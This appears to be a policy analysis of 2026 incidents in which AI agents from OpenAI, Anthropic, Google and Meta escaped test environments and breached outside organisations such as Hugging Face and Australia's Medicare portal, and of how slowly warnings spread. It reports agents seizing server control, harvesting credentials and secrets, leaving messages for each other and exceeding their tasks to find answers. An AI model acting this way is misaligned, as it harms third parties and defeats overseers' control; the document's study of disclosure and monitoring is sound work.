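On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The LinkedIn post announcing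 the request, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, presented state laws as a possible basis for a national standard.

Monitoring would address a real problem, since Anthropic took months to detect its own break-ins. The word "could" would also cover some near misses, such as when an agent is able to enter another company's systems but doesn't.

However, in the passages quoted from its post, OpenAI asks only for monitoring, not for a lower reporting threshold. Unless lawmakers also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer might have to watch for an attack like the one on Hugging Face and still have no duty to report it to the state. The proposal also covers only conduct that threatens third parties, so a developer would not have to monitor for an escape that stays inside its own systems, as in the password case.

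The request may also serve OpenAI's commercial interests. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said that new duties would cost smaller developers more and could become a "moat" that protects established ones, though he added that the safeguards might still be necessary. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it warned Newsom that early-stage teams, unlike large firms, often could not absorb the costs of compliance. Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by applying the monitoring duty only to large developers, as they did with the summaries of internal risk.

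Constantin reported doubts that any amendment could pass before the legislative session ended. In September, OpenAI also backed four other California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One would create a framework for independent safety assessments, and another would set standards for AI auditors. Lawmakers had removed this kind of outside assessment from SB 53.

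### Implementation in the first year

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The committee scheduled a hearing on the law's results, the *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*, for 27 October.

In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a guide to putting the law into practice, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), by Marta Ziosi and twelve co-authors. They describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose information about them, and the government checks their claims. They think California still needs to build its ability to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state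 to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

The Carnegie guide leaves California to decide, among other things, which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Better sorting would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because Cal OES did not think it was reportable. The recommendation on serious incidents is more relevant, and the simplest way to carry it out would be to lower the threshold for a loss of control.

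Some of the guide's contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. One co-author now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. They know the subject well, but the guide is not the work of disinterested outsiders.

The wording of SB 53 also matters outside California. In his signing statement, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Ziosi and her co-authors report that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Any state that copied California's definition of an incident would also copy its gaps, so a company that broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone would not have to report it there either.

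Cal OES's first annual report, due from January 2027, will be hard to interpret if it shows few or no incidents. Developers might have had no serious failures, had failures that fell below the reporting threshold, or broken the law by not reporting. Cal OES could make the figures more useful by publishing how many reports it received from the public and how many it judged not to qualify. Those counts would reveal near misses only if someone reported them. SB 53 encourages voluntary reports about less powerful models, but only for incidents that would have been reportable for a frontier model.

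## How long warnings took in 2026

By the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all confirmed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during training or testing. Five of these cases show how long warnings took and who sent them.

| Case | Failure | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to an authority | Notice to other developers | Public disclosure |
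|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, probably by 7 September | 21 July, through its public statement. Any private notice unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 15 September, when the affected agency told the national cyber agency | Unknown | 24 September, by the Australian prime minister |
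| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | Unknown | 30 July, through its public statement. Any private notice unknown | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Meta | Unknown | By late July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August, by Meta |
| Google | May | Late July | Yes, date unknown | Yes, date unknown | Unknown | 18 September, after a press report |

An average of these delays would be misleading. Apart from the attack on Hugging Face itself, developers learned of all these failures within about three weeks of OpenAI's statement of 21 July, which prompted searches of old test records. A failure from April therefore took about three months to find, and one from June about eight weeks. The difference reflects when the failures happened and is weak evidence of how carefully each company was watching.

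Three of the five cases (Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's) involved the same fault at the testing firm Irregular, and the other two happened at OpenAI. After Anthropic's statement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. More companies have since come forward, but mostly about the fault at Irregular.

Any failures that remain hidden are missing from the table, and their delays are still growing. The table also leaves out any private warning that led a developer to close a gap in time, because there would be no incident to record. A company that searches thoroughly will look worse than one that doesn't search at all. OpenAI, for example, found the Medicare breach by going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

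### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In its test system, many agents could fetch software packages from an internal server but were not supposed to have open internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had used a weakness in that server to reach the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

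On 5 July, after the server stopped working, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and on 11 July they began taking data from Hugging Face. That was 46 days after the activity in May, 14 days after the alert in June and six days after OpenAI discovered the takeover.

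Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Part of the problem was poor communication within the company. In May, a team had seen agents leaving messages for one another on the server, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the messages or understand why they mattered.

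One warning did go out quickly. On 6 July, the day after discovering the takeover, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the bug the agents had used, in an ordinary coordinated disclosure. A notice about the agents' behaviour would have been more useful to Hugging Face and rival developers, but OpenAI's account of that week doesn't mention one. Fixing the bug didn't change that behaviour, and within days the agents had found another way out.

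### How OpenAI learned of its own role

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had also reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, this time about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's server, so OpenAI got some of the evidence of what its agents had done from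 the victim.

OpenAI told Hugging Face one day after the alert on 19 July and published its first statement on 21 July. That is quick measured from the alert, but the first theft of data happened nine days before OpenAI told Hugging Face and ten days before it told the public.

A week later, OpenAI (2026) added to that first, preliminary statement. It said that the unnamed model in the attack was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that dated corrections of this kind preserve what a company knew and when, so they are not evidence that public reporting failed.

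The full investigation took longer. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked the main technical findings, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, assessed how the models had behaved. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement. By then Anthropic had found its own breaches, notified the affected organisations and published an account. If OpenAI had said nothing until its investigation was complete, Anthropic might have started its search a month later than it did.

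### The 84 days of the Medicare breach

The agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal was running on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally. Its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figure, it gained non-public access to the portal and looked through technical files and source code, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records.

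OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, but it was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in. The delay was 83 days in Australian time.

OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of those 84 days. It found out in August, after at least 44 days and probably closer to 55. OpenAI says it discovered the breach in mid-August, and documents released to the Australian parliament in November show that its security team had recorded it by 12 August.

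A deadline running from discovery could not have shortened those first weeks, but it could have shortened the 29 days or more that followed. Counted from 12 August, the EU Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have ended on 17 August, saving 24 days. California's 15-day deadline would have ended on 27 August, saving 14 days. These savings assume that the rules covered the breach and that the regulator passed the report to Services Australia, since both deadlines are for telling a regulator, not the victim.

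OpenAI had less excuse for the second part of the delay because it was already contacting other victims. On 28 July it said it was notifying the owners of affected services directly as its review continued. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had been trying to devise a standard for its voluntary disclosures and should probably have consulted more people, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

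OpenAI published its framework for such disclosures on 16 September, along with reports on six other incidents. The time limits are six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, according to an Australian official's email quoted by Information Age. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has a separate "Slow Track" for incidents involving outside organisations, and intends to publish a first notice about each as early as it can. It makes sense to delay publishing the details of a security hole that is still open, but the developer should immediately tell the organisation that has to close it.

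### After the email arrived

Services Australia lost time too. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They found it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began checking whether the vulnerability was real after the weekend. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed it, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber agency) and took the portal offline, more than five and a half days after OpenAI sent its warning.

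The agency rated the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until 19 September. On 18 September, Services Australia's head of information security had written that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The recipient of the warning therefore caused some of the delay in telling the public.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. He criticised OpenAI for the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

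Four days later OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its review had also found activity on the websites of three other Australian public bodies. At one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents had tried to get round access controls and failed. OpenAI chose to make this near miss public, although the Medicare breach was already in the news.

OpenAI has since been much faster. Kwon told the October hearing that the company would now notify affected organisations before it fully understood what had happened, and that in the previous week it had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI did this without a new legal deadline, as Australia had not yet passed a dedicated AI law. But it was under intense public scrutiny at the time, and one quick notice does not show that later ones will be as fast.

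### One fault at four developers

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular considers the breaches in its tests of models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a single issue and says it told the companies in late July. The OpenAI breach in this group, which the company disclosed on 4 August, is separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Some press accounts, such as Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, also link Irregular to that attack, but OpenAI's technical report describes the test behind it as internal.

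The dates suggest that the warning passed from one company to the next. OpenAI made its statement about Hugging Face on 21 July. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began its search two days later and suspended all its cyber tests when it saw signs that models might have had internet access. Anthropic told Irregular about the breaches on 27 July, and Irregular told the other developers before the end of the month. Antena 3 reports that Irregular contacted Google after learning about Hugging Face, though Anthropic's notice may also have prompted the contact.

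If this reconstruction is right, a warning spread from OpenAI to Anthropic, Irregular, Google and Meta in about ten days. It began with a public statement, and none of the companies has said that a confidential channel or a legal duty was involved.

Public disclosure took longer in some cases than in others. Anthropic published its account three days after telling Irregular, and Meta disclosed its case in August. Google confirmed its breaches on 18 September, about seven weeks after hearing from Irregular and only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

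Google said its model had done no damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also argued no announcement was necessary because its safety measures had worked, with Gemini stopping each time it detected that it had reached a real company. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, as saying that the company had made sure the three organisations knew. Google also says it notified authorities, but it gave no date for either notice.

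Google's silence probably did little harm to Irregular's other customers, who had already received a warning. But other testing firms could have used the details. In one of the tests, Gemini's fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model guessed the real company's password. In the other two, it found real companies' login details in public code repositories. A firm that invents companies for its own exercises could have checked whether any of the names belonged to real ones.

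Meta said its case involved neither an escape from a secure test environment nor an advanced cyberattack. The date of the failure is not public, so nobody outside Meta can work out how long its warning took.

Anthropic and Meta were the only developers in the table to disclose their cases before anyone else did. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, the Australian government announced the Medicare breach, and a newspaper revealed Google's case. Going first is a poor measure of openness, though, because OpenAI could not have disclosed an attack it hadn't connected to its own agents, and in the Medicare case the affected agency wanted a say in when OpenAI went public.

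### Could earlier warnings have prevented later failures?

An early warning would have been most useful at Irregular. One of Anthropic's models got out of a test there in April, and Gemini got out in May. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes Irregular as saying the "same issue" was behind Gemini's escape. If someone had noticed the breach in April and Irregular had closed the connection for all its customers, Gemini would probably not have reached the three companies.

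Nobody noticed in April, so there was no warning to pass on. Such breaches are easy to miss. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the three incidents Anthropic found in July involved six test runs, or about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic searched. A company that checked a few hundred logs at random would almost certainly have found nothing. Even a full search may miss incidents, and Anthropic later reported a fourth.

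A warning from OpenAI in late May would have come too late to prevent the April breach, but it might have led Anthropic to find that breach sooner. If OpenAI had told other developers on 27 May that its agents had reached the internet from a restricted test environment, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic would have found the April breach by about 30 May. It would have told Irregular by 2 June, eight weeks earlier than it did, and Irregular could have stopped any later breaches.

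This scenario is optimistic because a developer has more reason to search its records immediately when it hears about a break-in at a well-known company than when it hears about odd traffic on a rival's server. The notice would have had to explain why the traffic mattered, and OpenAI's own responders had not yet worked that out.

Hugging Face might have benefited more directly from a warning. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used leaked Hugging Face login tokens to set up a relay on the company's site. If OpenAI had recognised this and told Hugging Face, the company could have searched for other leaked tokens and might have found the 14 that an agent discovered in a public dataset on 10 July, the day before the attack. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the activity in May was connected to the attack. The agents also exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, so cancelling the tokens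 might only have slowed them down.

The Medicare breach also came after the warning signs in May, but a notice about sealed test machines would not have prevented it, because the agent's job was to look up public information online. It went further than OpenAI had authorised. A more general warning about agents that can't complete their tasks might have helped. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't complete a spreadsheet task tried to break through the barriers to get the missing files. The Medicare agent did much the same when it could not find a spending figure, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test. A company that had recognised the pattern in May could have searched for other agents with tasks they couldn't complete, instead of looking only at one server.

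One later failure clearly built on an earlier one. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys and code that other agents had left behind after taking over the package server earlier that month. They used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had not removed the keys and code because it had not yet discovered the earlier takeover.

### The pace of releases and the pace of agents

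Long delays matter more when new models come out quickly, because a rival may release a model with the same weakness before the warning arrives. On 26 August OpenAI still described Astra as its next model. Before the end of the year, the safety company Gray Swan had tested a version called GPT-6.2 Astra. An 84-day delay would cover most of that period. Google's breaches took longer to become public, at least 110 days from the end of May. One company's version numbers are only a rough guide to how quickly models change, since some updates change little, but warnings that take three or four months can arrive after the release of the model they would have helped to fix.

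Release dates also understate the problem, because companies use models internally before releasing them and never release some of them. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype, and the Medicare agent's model was also for internal use only. One of the three models in Anthropic's breaches was an internal research model that the company did not intend for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A rule that required companies to report a model's failures only when they released it would not have covered the failures of any of these internal models.

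The model OpenAI's agents were using on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, though its later training differed. Agents running on that model took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems more than five weeks before OpenAI published a report that still called Astra its next model. A weakness the models shared could therefore have caused damage well before any customer used Astra.

Agents act within hours. At Hugging Face, they went from running commands on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. About 44 hours after first extracting confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, they were copying its private source code. The shortest reporting deadline in the EU's Code is two days, so even if the clock had started at that first theft, the deadline would have passed only after the agents took the source code.

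OpenAI's responders had the same difficulty on 19 July. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12.03 UTC, and the responders began stopping the tests at 17.37. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's systems. They also solved one of the exercises in the test, three minutes before the shutdown began.

The agents also worked through weekends. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from a Saturday to a Monday, and the company has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare breach and called for urgent human review. Measures like these can limit an attack in progress, but a written report to a regulator will almost always arrive too late to do so.

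Rival developers have more time, because a warning only has to reach them before one of their own agents finds a similar way out. But they may not have long. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over its server. If its rivals test as often, a warning that takes even a week could arrive after several more rounds of testing.

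## Whether competition and secrecy discourage warnings

In most of the 2026 cases, the longest delay came before the developer noticed the failure. Competition may have contributed to that delay if companies hurried their tests, but it has a more direct effect later, when a company knows about a failure and is deciding whether to tell anyone.

### A developer's choice

A company that considers only its own interests will send a warning if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs:

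**R + pD + L > C + S + H + T**

On the left, R is the value of the help the company expects in return. D is what the company would lose from an industry-wide disaster, for instance through lost customers or emergency restrictions, and p is how much the warning lowers the chance of such a disaster. L is the liability the company avoids by not hiding the failure. On the right, C is damage to the company's reputation, S is the cost of lawsuits, H is the help the warning gives rivals, and T is the cost of any launch delay.

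In the earlier example, an agent used a stray password to leave its test environment and did no damage. Its developer could tell five rivals about the incident in confidence. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Term | Assumption | Expected value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Help in return (R) | Rivals' own warnings save some engineering time | 3 |
| Disaster avoided (pD) | The chance falls from 2% to 1%, and a disaster would cost the developer $1 billion | 10 |
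| Liability avoided (L) | The failure might come out later, and a court might punish the silence | 2 |
| **Total benefit** | | **15** |
| Reputation (C) | The notice has a 10% chance of leaking, which would cost $80 million | 8 |
| Lawsuits (S) | Someone might use the notice as evidence | 4 |
| Help to rivals (H) | Rivals save some testing time | 2 |
| Delay (T) | A large customer might ask for extra checks before the launch | 6 |
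| **Total cost** | | **20** |

The developer keeps quiet because it would expect to lose $5 million by speaking. A more secure channel would reverse the decision. If it cut the chance of a leak from 10% to 3%, the reputational cost would fall to $2.4 million and the total cost to $14.4 million, slightly less than the benefit. Protection from lawsuits alone would not be enough, since the total cost would still be $16 million. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would not be enough either, even if the developer were certain to pay it.

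The decision also changes if the failure will become public anyway. If a company's agent has broken into somebody else's systems, the victim may announce it, as Hugging Face did. Silence then does little to protect the company's reputation. Without the reputational cost, the total cost is $12 million, and the developer does better to disclose the failure. The incentive to stay silent is stronger for near misses in which an escape stays inside the developer's own systems, because there is no victim to reveal them.

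The developer's calculation also leaves out most of a warning's benefit. If each of the five rivals would lose $1 billion in a disaster, the same warning is worth another $50 million to them. Companies will therefore send too few warnings even if each acts sensibly in its own interest.

### The economics of sharing security information

Economists studied a similar problem two decades ago, when the US government was encouraging companies to exchange information about computer security. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that each protect one set of data. Each company lowers its risk of a breach by spending on security, and it also benefits from what the other learns and shares. Each chooses the spending that minimises the sum of its security costs and expected losses.

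If someone enforces the sharing, both companies gain. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a company as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each company would spend $10 million alone, and each shares half of what it learns (these numbers are also invented). Each then spends about $6.7 million and gets the equivalent of $3.3 million from the other, so both are as safe as they would be alone while spending a third less.

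However, each company can do better by breaking the agreement. If one stops sharing while its partner still shares half, the partner goes back to spending $10 million. The company that stopped gets $5 million worth of protection from that spending, so it has to spend only $5 million itself. Its partner has the same incentive. Gordon and colleagues prove that if companies can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything.

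This happens even though, in their model, sharing doesn't lose a company any customers or lead to lawsuits. It hurts the sender only because a well-informed partner spends less on its own security and so has less to pass on. Sharing can even leave a company less secure. In one numerical example, a company that receives information cuts its own security spending so much that its risk of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, although its total costs still fall.

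Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, with a fixed rebate, so a company pays if it withholds a useful warning. Whoever ran the scheme would need to know how each member's spending affected its risk. The Frontier Model Forum could hardly do this for escaping agents, because nobody can reliably estimate the risk. Gordon and colleagues also mention subsidies, government-backed insurance and regulation.

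Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by adding customers to the model. In their version, two companies with competing products decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set their prices. A company that shares may lose customers if the information leaks. But sharing also makes customers trust the competitor's product more, so the competitor can charge a higher price, which lets the company that shared raise its own.

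That benefit is greatest when the two products are very similar, because similar products are the most exposed to price wars. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore find that sharing can increase as a market becomes more competitive. Large companies gain more from sharing than small ones, and one company's sharing encourages the other to share. The result holds only if sharing increases demand for the partner's product. If it reduced that demand, neither company would share anything.

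Both models rest on assumptions that fit frontier developers only in part.

| Assumption | Model | Does it hold for frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|
| One company's breach does not affect the other's profits | Gordon and colleagues | No. Customers may switch to the rival, or lose trust in AI agents generally |
| Sharing does no harm to the sender's reputation | Gordon and colleagues | No. A leaked notice could be embarrassing and costly |
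| Each company knows how much the other shares | Gordon and colleagues | No. A company cannot see the warnings that a rival withholds |
| Shared information never makes the recipient's own spending more valuable | Gordon and colleagues | Not always. A warning can show a company where to search |
| Customers know about the sharing and reward it | Gal-Or and Ghose | Doubtful. Forum members share in confidence and publish no figures |
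| Companies compete through prices | Gal-Or and Ghose | Partly. They also compete on capability and release dates |
| There are two companies, which play the game once | Both | No. The Forum has six members, who deal with one another for years |

Gordon and colleagues' result depends most on their assumption about spending. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its old test runs, so the warning increased Anthropic's effort. Gordon and colleagues mention such a case in a footnote but call it unrealistic. If a warning does increase the partner's effort, their equations give the opposite result. The partner searches harder and has more to share in return, provided the partner shares what it finds.

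Gal-Or and Ghose's result is harder to apply to AI. If buyers want the most capable model, a warning that saves a rival two weeks of repairs may help the rival launch first, and a small rise in prices would not make up for that. Gal-Or and Ghose also find that sharing becomes less attractive when security costs rise with sales and shared information lowers those costs, because the rival can then cut its prices. This could apply to AI agents, since monitoring a million tasks costs more than monitoring a thousand.

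In their model, competitors do have a reason to cooperate when sharing makes customers more willing to buy from all of them. If customers judge AI agents as a group, the escape of one company's agent could cost every developer sales, and warnings would protect the market they all depend on. But if customers move to the rival with the better record, each developer has a reason to let the others make mistakes rather than warn them.

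### Pressure from rivals, courts and investors

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories described "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each gains individually by refusing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

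The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel this pressure, but it is about slowing down, which is a much bigger sacrifice than sending a warning. A developer can tell its rivals about a stray password and still launch a model the next day. Competition discourages warnings mainly when they might lead to a delay. Time spent repairing the test machines is not a delay caused by the warning, because the developer should repair them whether or not it tells anyone.

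The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* argues that companies will slow down together only if each can check that the others are doing so. A promise to share warnings is at least as hard to check as a promise to slow down.

The threat of lawsuits became more serious in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but other developers' lawyers will notice that a record of past incidents can help plaintiffs. As with the EU's proceedings, the effect on disclosure will depend on whether the court punishes the incidents or any attempt to hide them.

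A planned sale of shares to the public increases both the benefits and the costs of disclosure. Gordon and colleagues cite research finding that some security breaches significantly reduced companies' market value. If a developer hoped to raise $20 billion, a 1% fall in the share price would cost it $200 million, ten times the total cost in the invented example. Such a company has a strong reason to keep bad news quiet until after the sale.

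US securities law allows investors to sue if a prospectus misleads them by omitting an important fact. Hiding a serious failure is therefore risky, but a company has little reason to mention a model's harmless escape, which few investors would consider important. A prospectus is also a poor way to warn other developers, because a company publishes it when it wants to sell shares, which may be months after the failure.

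### Secrets that protect the public and secrets that protect the company

Some information, such as working jailbreaks and the details of unfixed flaws, should stay secret to protect the public. A developer can also reasonably hold back its conclusions during an investigation, since a wrong guess about the cause could mislead other companies.

These reasons usually apply to only part of the information, and some apply only for a time. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said it would share more about its incidents after finishing two studies. It also described changes it had already made to containment and monitoring, and practices it had developed for outside evaluators. It provisionally attributed the incidents to weak operational security, "motivated reasoning" by its models, and the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow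 task. Rivals could begin checking for these problems without waiting for the studies.

Other secrets mainly protect the company, such as its training methods, its mistakes and evidence someone might use to sue it. Anthropic gives reasons of both kinds in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Commercial secrecy is legitimate, since companies would have less reason to pay for research that rivals could immediately copy. But a developer can usually describe a safety failure without revealing how it trains its models.

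In the password case, the developer can safely reveal everything about the escape once it has cancelled the password and closed the route out, so staying silent after that would protect only the developer.

### What outside evaluators may reveal

Outside evaluators often see developers' unpublished information and accept restrictions on its use in return. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could include in its public report.

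In November 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models work against their developers, agreed more detailed terms with OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

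Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. It makes it harder for OpenAI to turn a critical report into a reassuring one. It is less useful for warning rivals, because a rival that learns only that OpenAI withheld some evidence still does not know what to check.

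An evaluator that works with several developers might be the first to notice that they share a weakness. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week attack on Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and in October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with Redwood Research. Both uncovered new vulnerabilities. If an evaluator found the same serious flaw at two companies, a typical confidentiality agreement would mean it could not, without permission, tell the second company that the first also had the flaw. Developers could allow evaluators to pass on a short, anonymous description of a flaw after a fixed number of days.

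Security is another reason to restrict what evaluators can keep and share. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer may therefore reasonably insist that evaluators examine the most dangerous material only on the developer's premises.

### Employees who speak up

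Employees may know about a failure that their company has decided to keep quiet. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees for disclosing dangers, or to prevent the disclosure by contract, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

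This protection would be of limited use in the password case. The employee might find it hard to argue that a harmless escape showed a substantial danger of catastrophe, and the company would probably have broken no reporting rule. The law also covers only disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can deal with the problem. It does not cover a message to a rival developer or an outside evaluator, although either might be able to act sooner.

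The EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. These protections can cover contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger, they also cover people who disclose a breach publicly. But someone who reports a near miss may have to show good reason to think that the company broke a rule.

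In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. It is not clear from the public statements who is right, but the dispute alone could make other employees hesitate to talk to an evaluator. Clear written rules on what employees may tell evaluators would help both sides.

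### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a developer and have access similar to an employee's. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them as the first of three steps towards a slower pace of AI development. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day. The law firm Holland & Knight says the evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents in real time, much as government supervisors work inside large banks.

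These evaluators could discover failures that a company has missed or would rather not mention. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators inside the company could examine models during training and internal use, as well as the procedures meant to control them.

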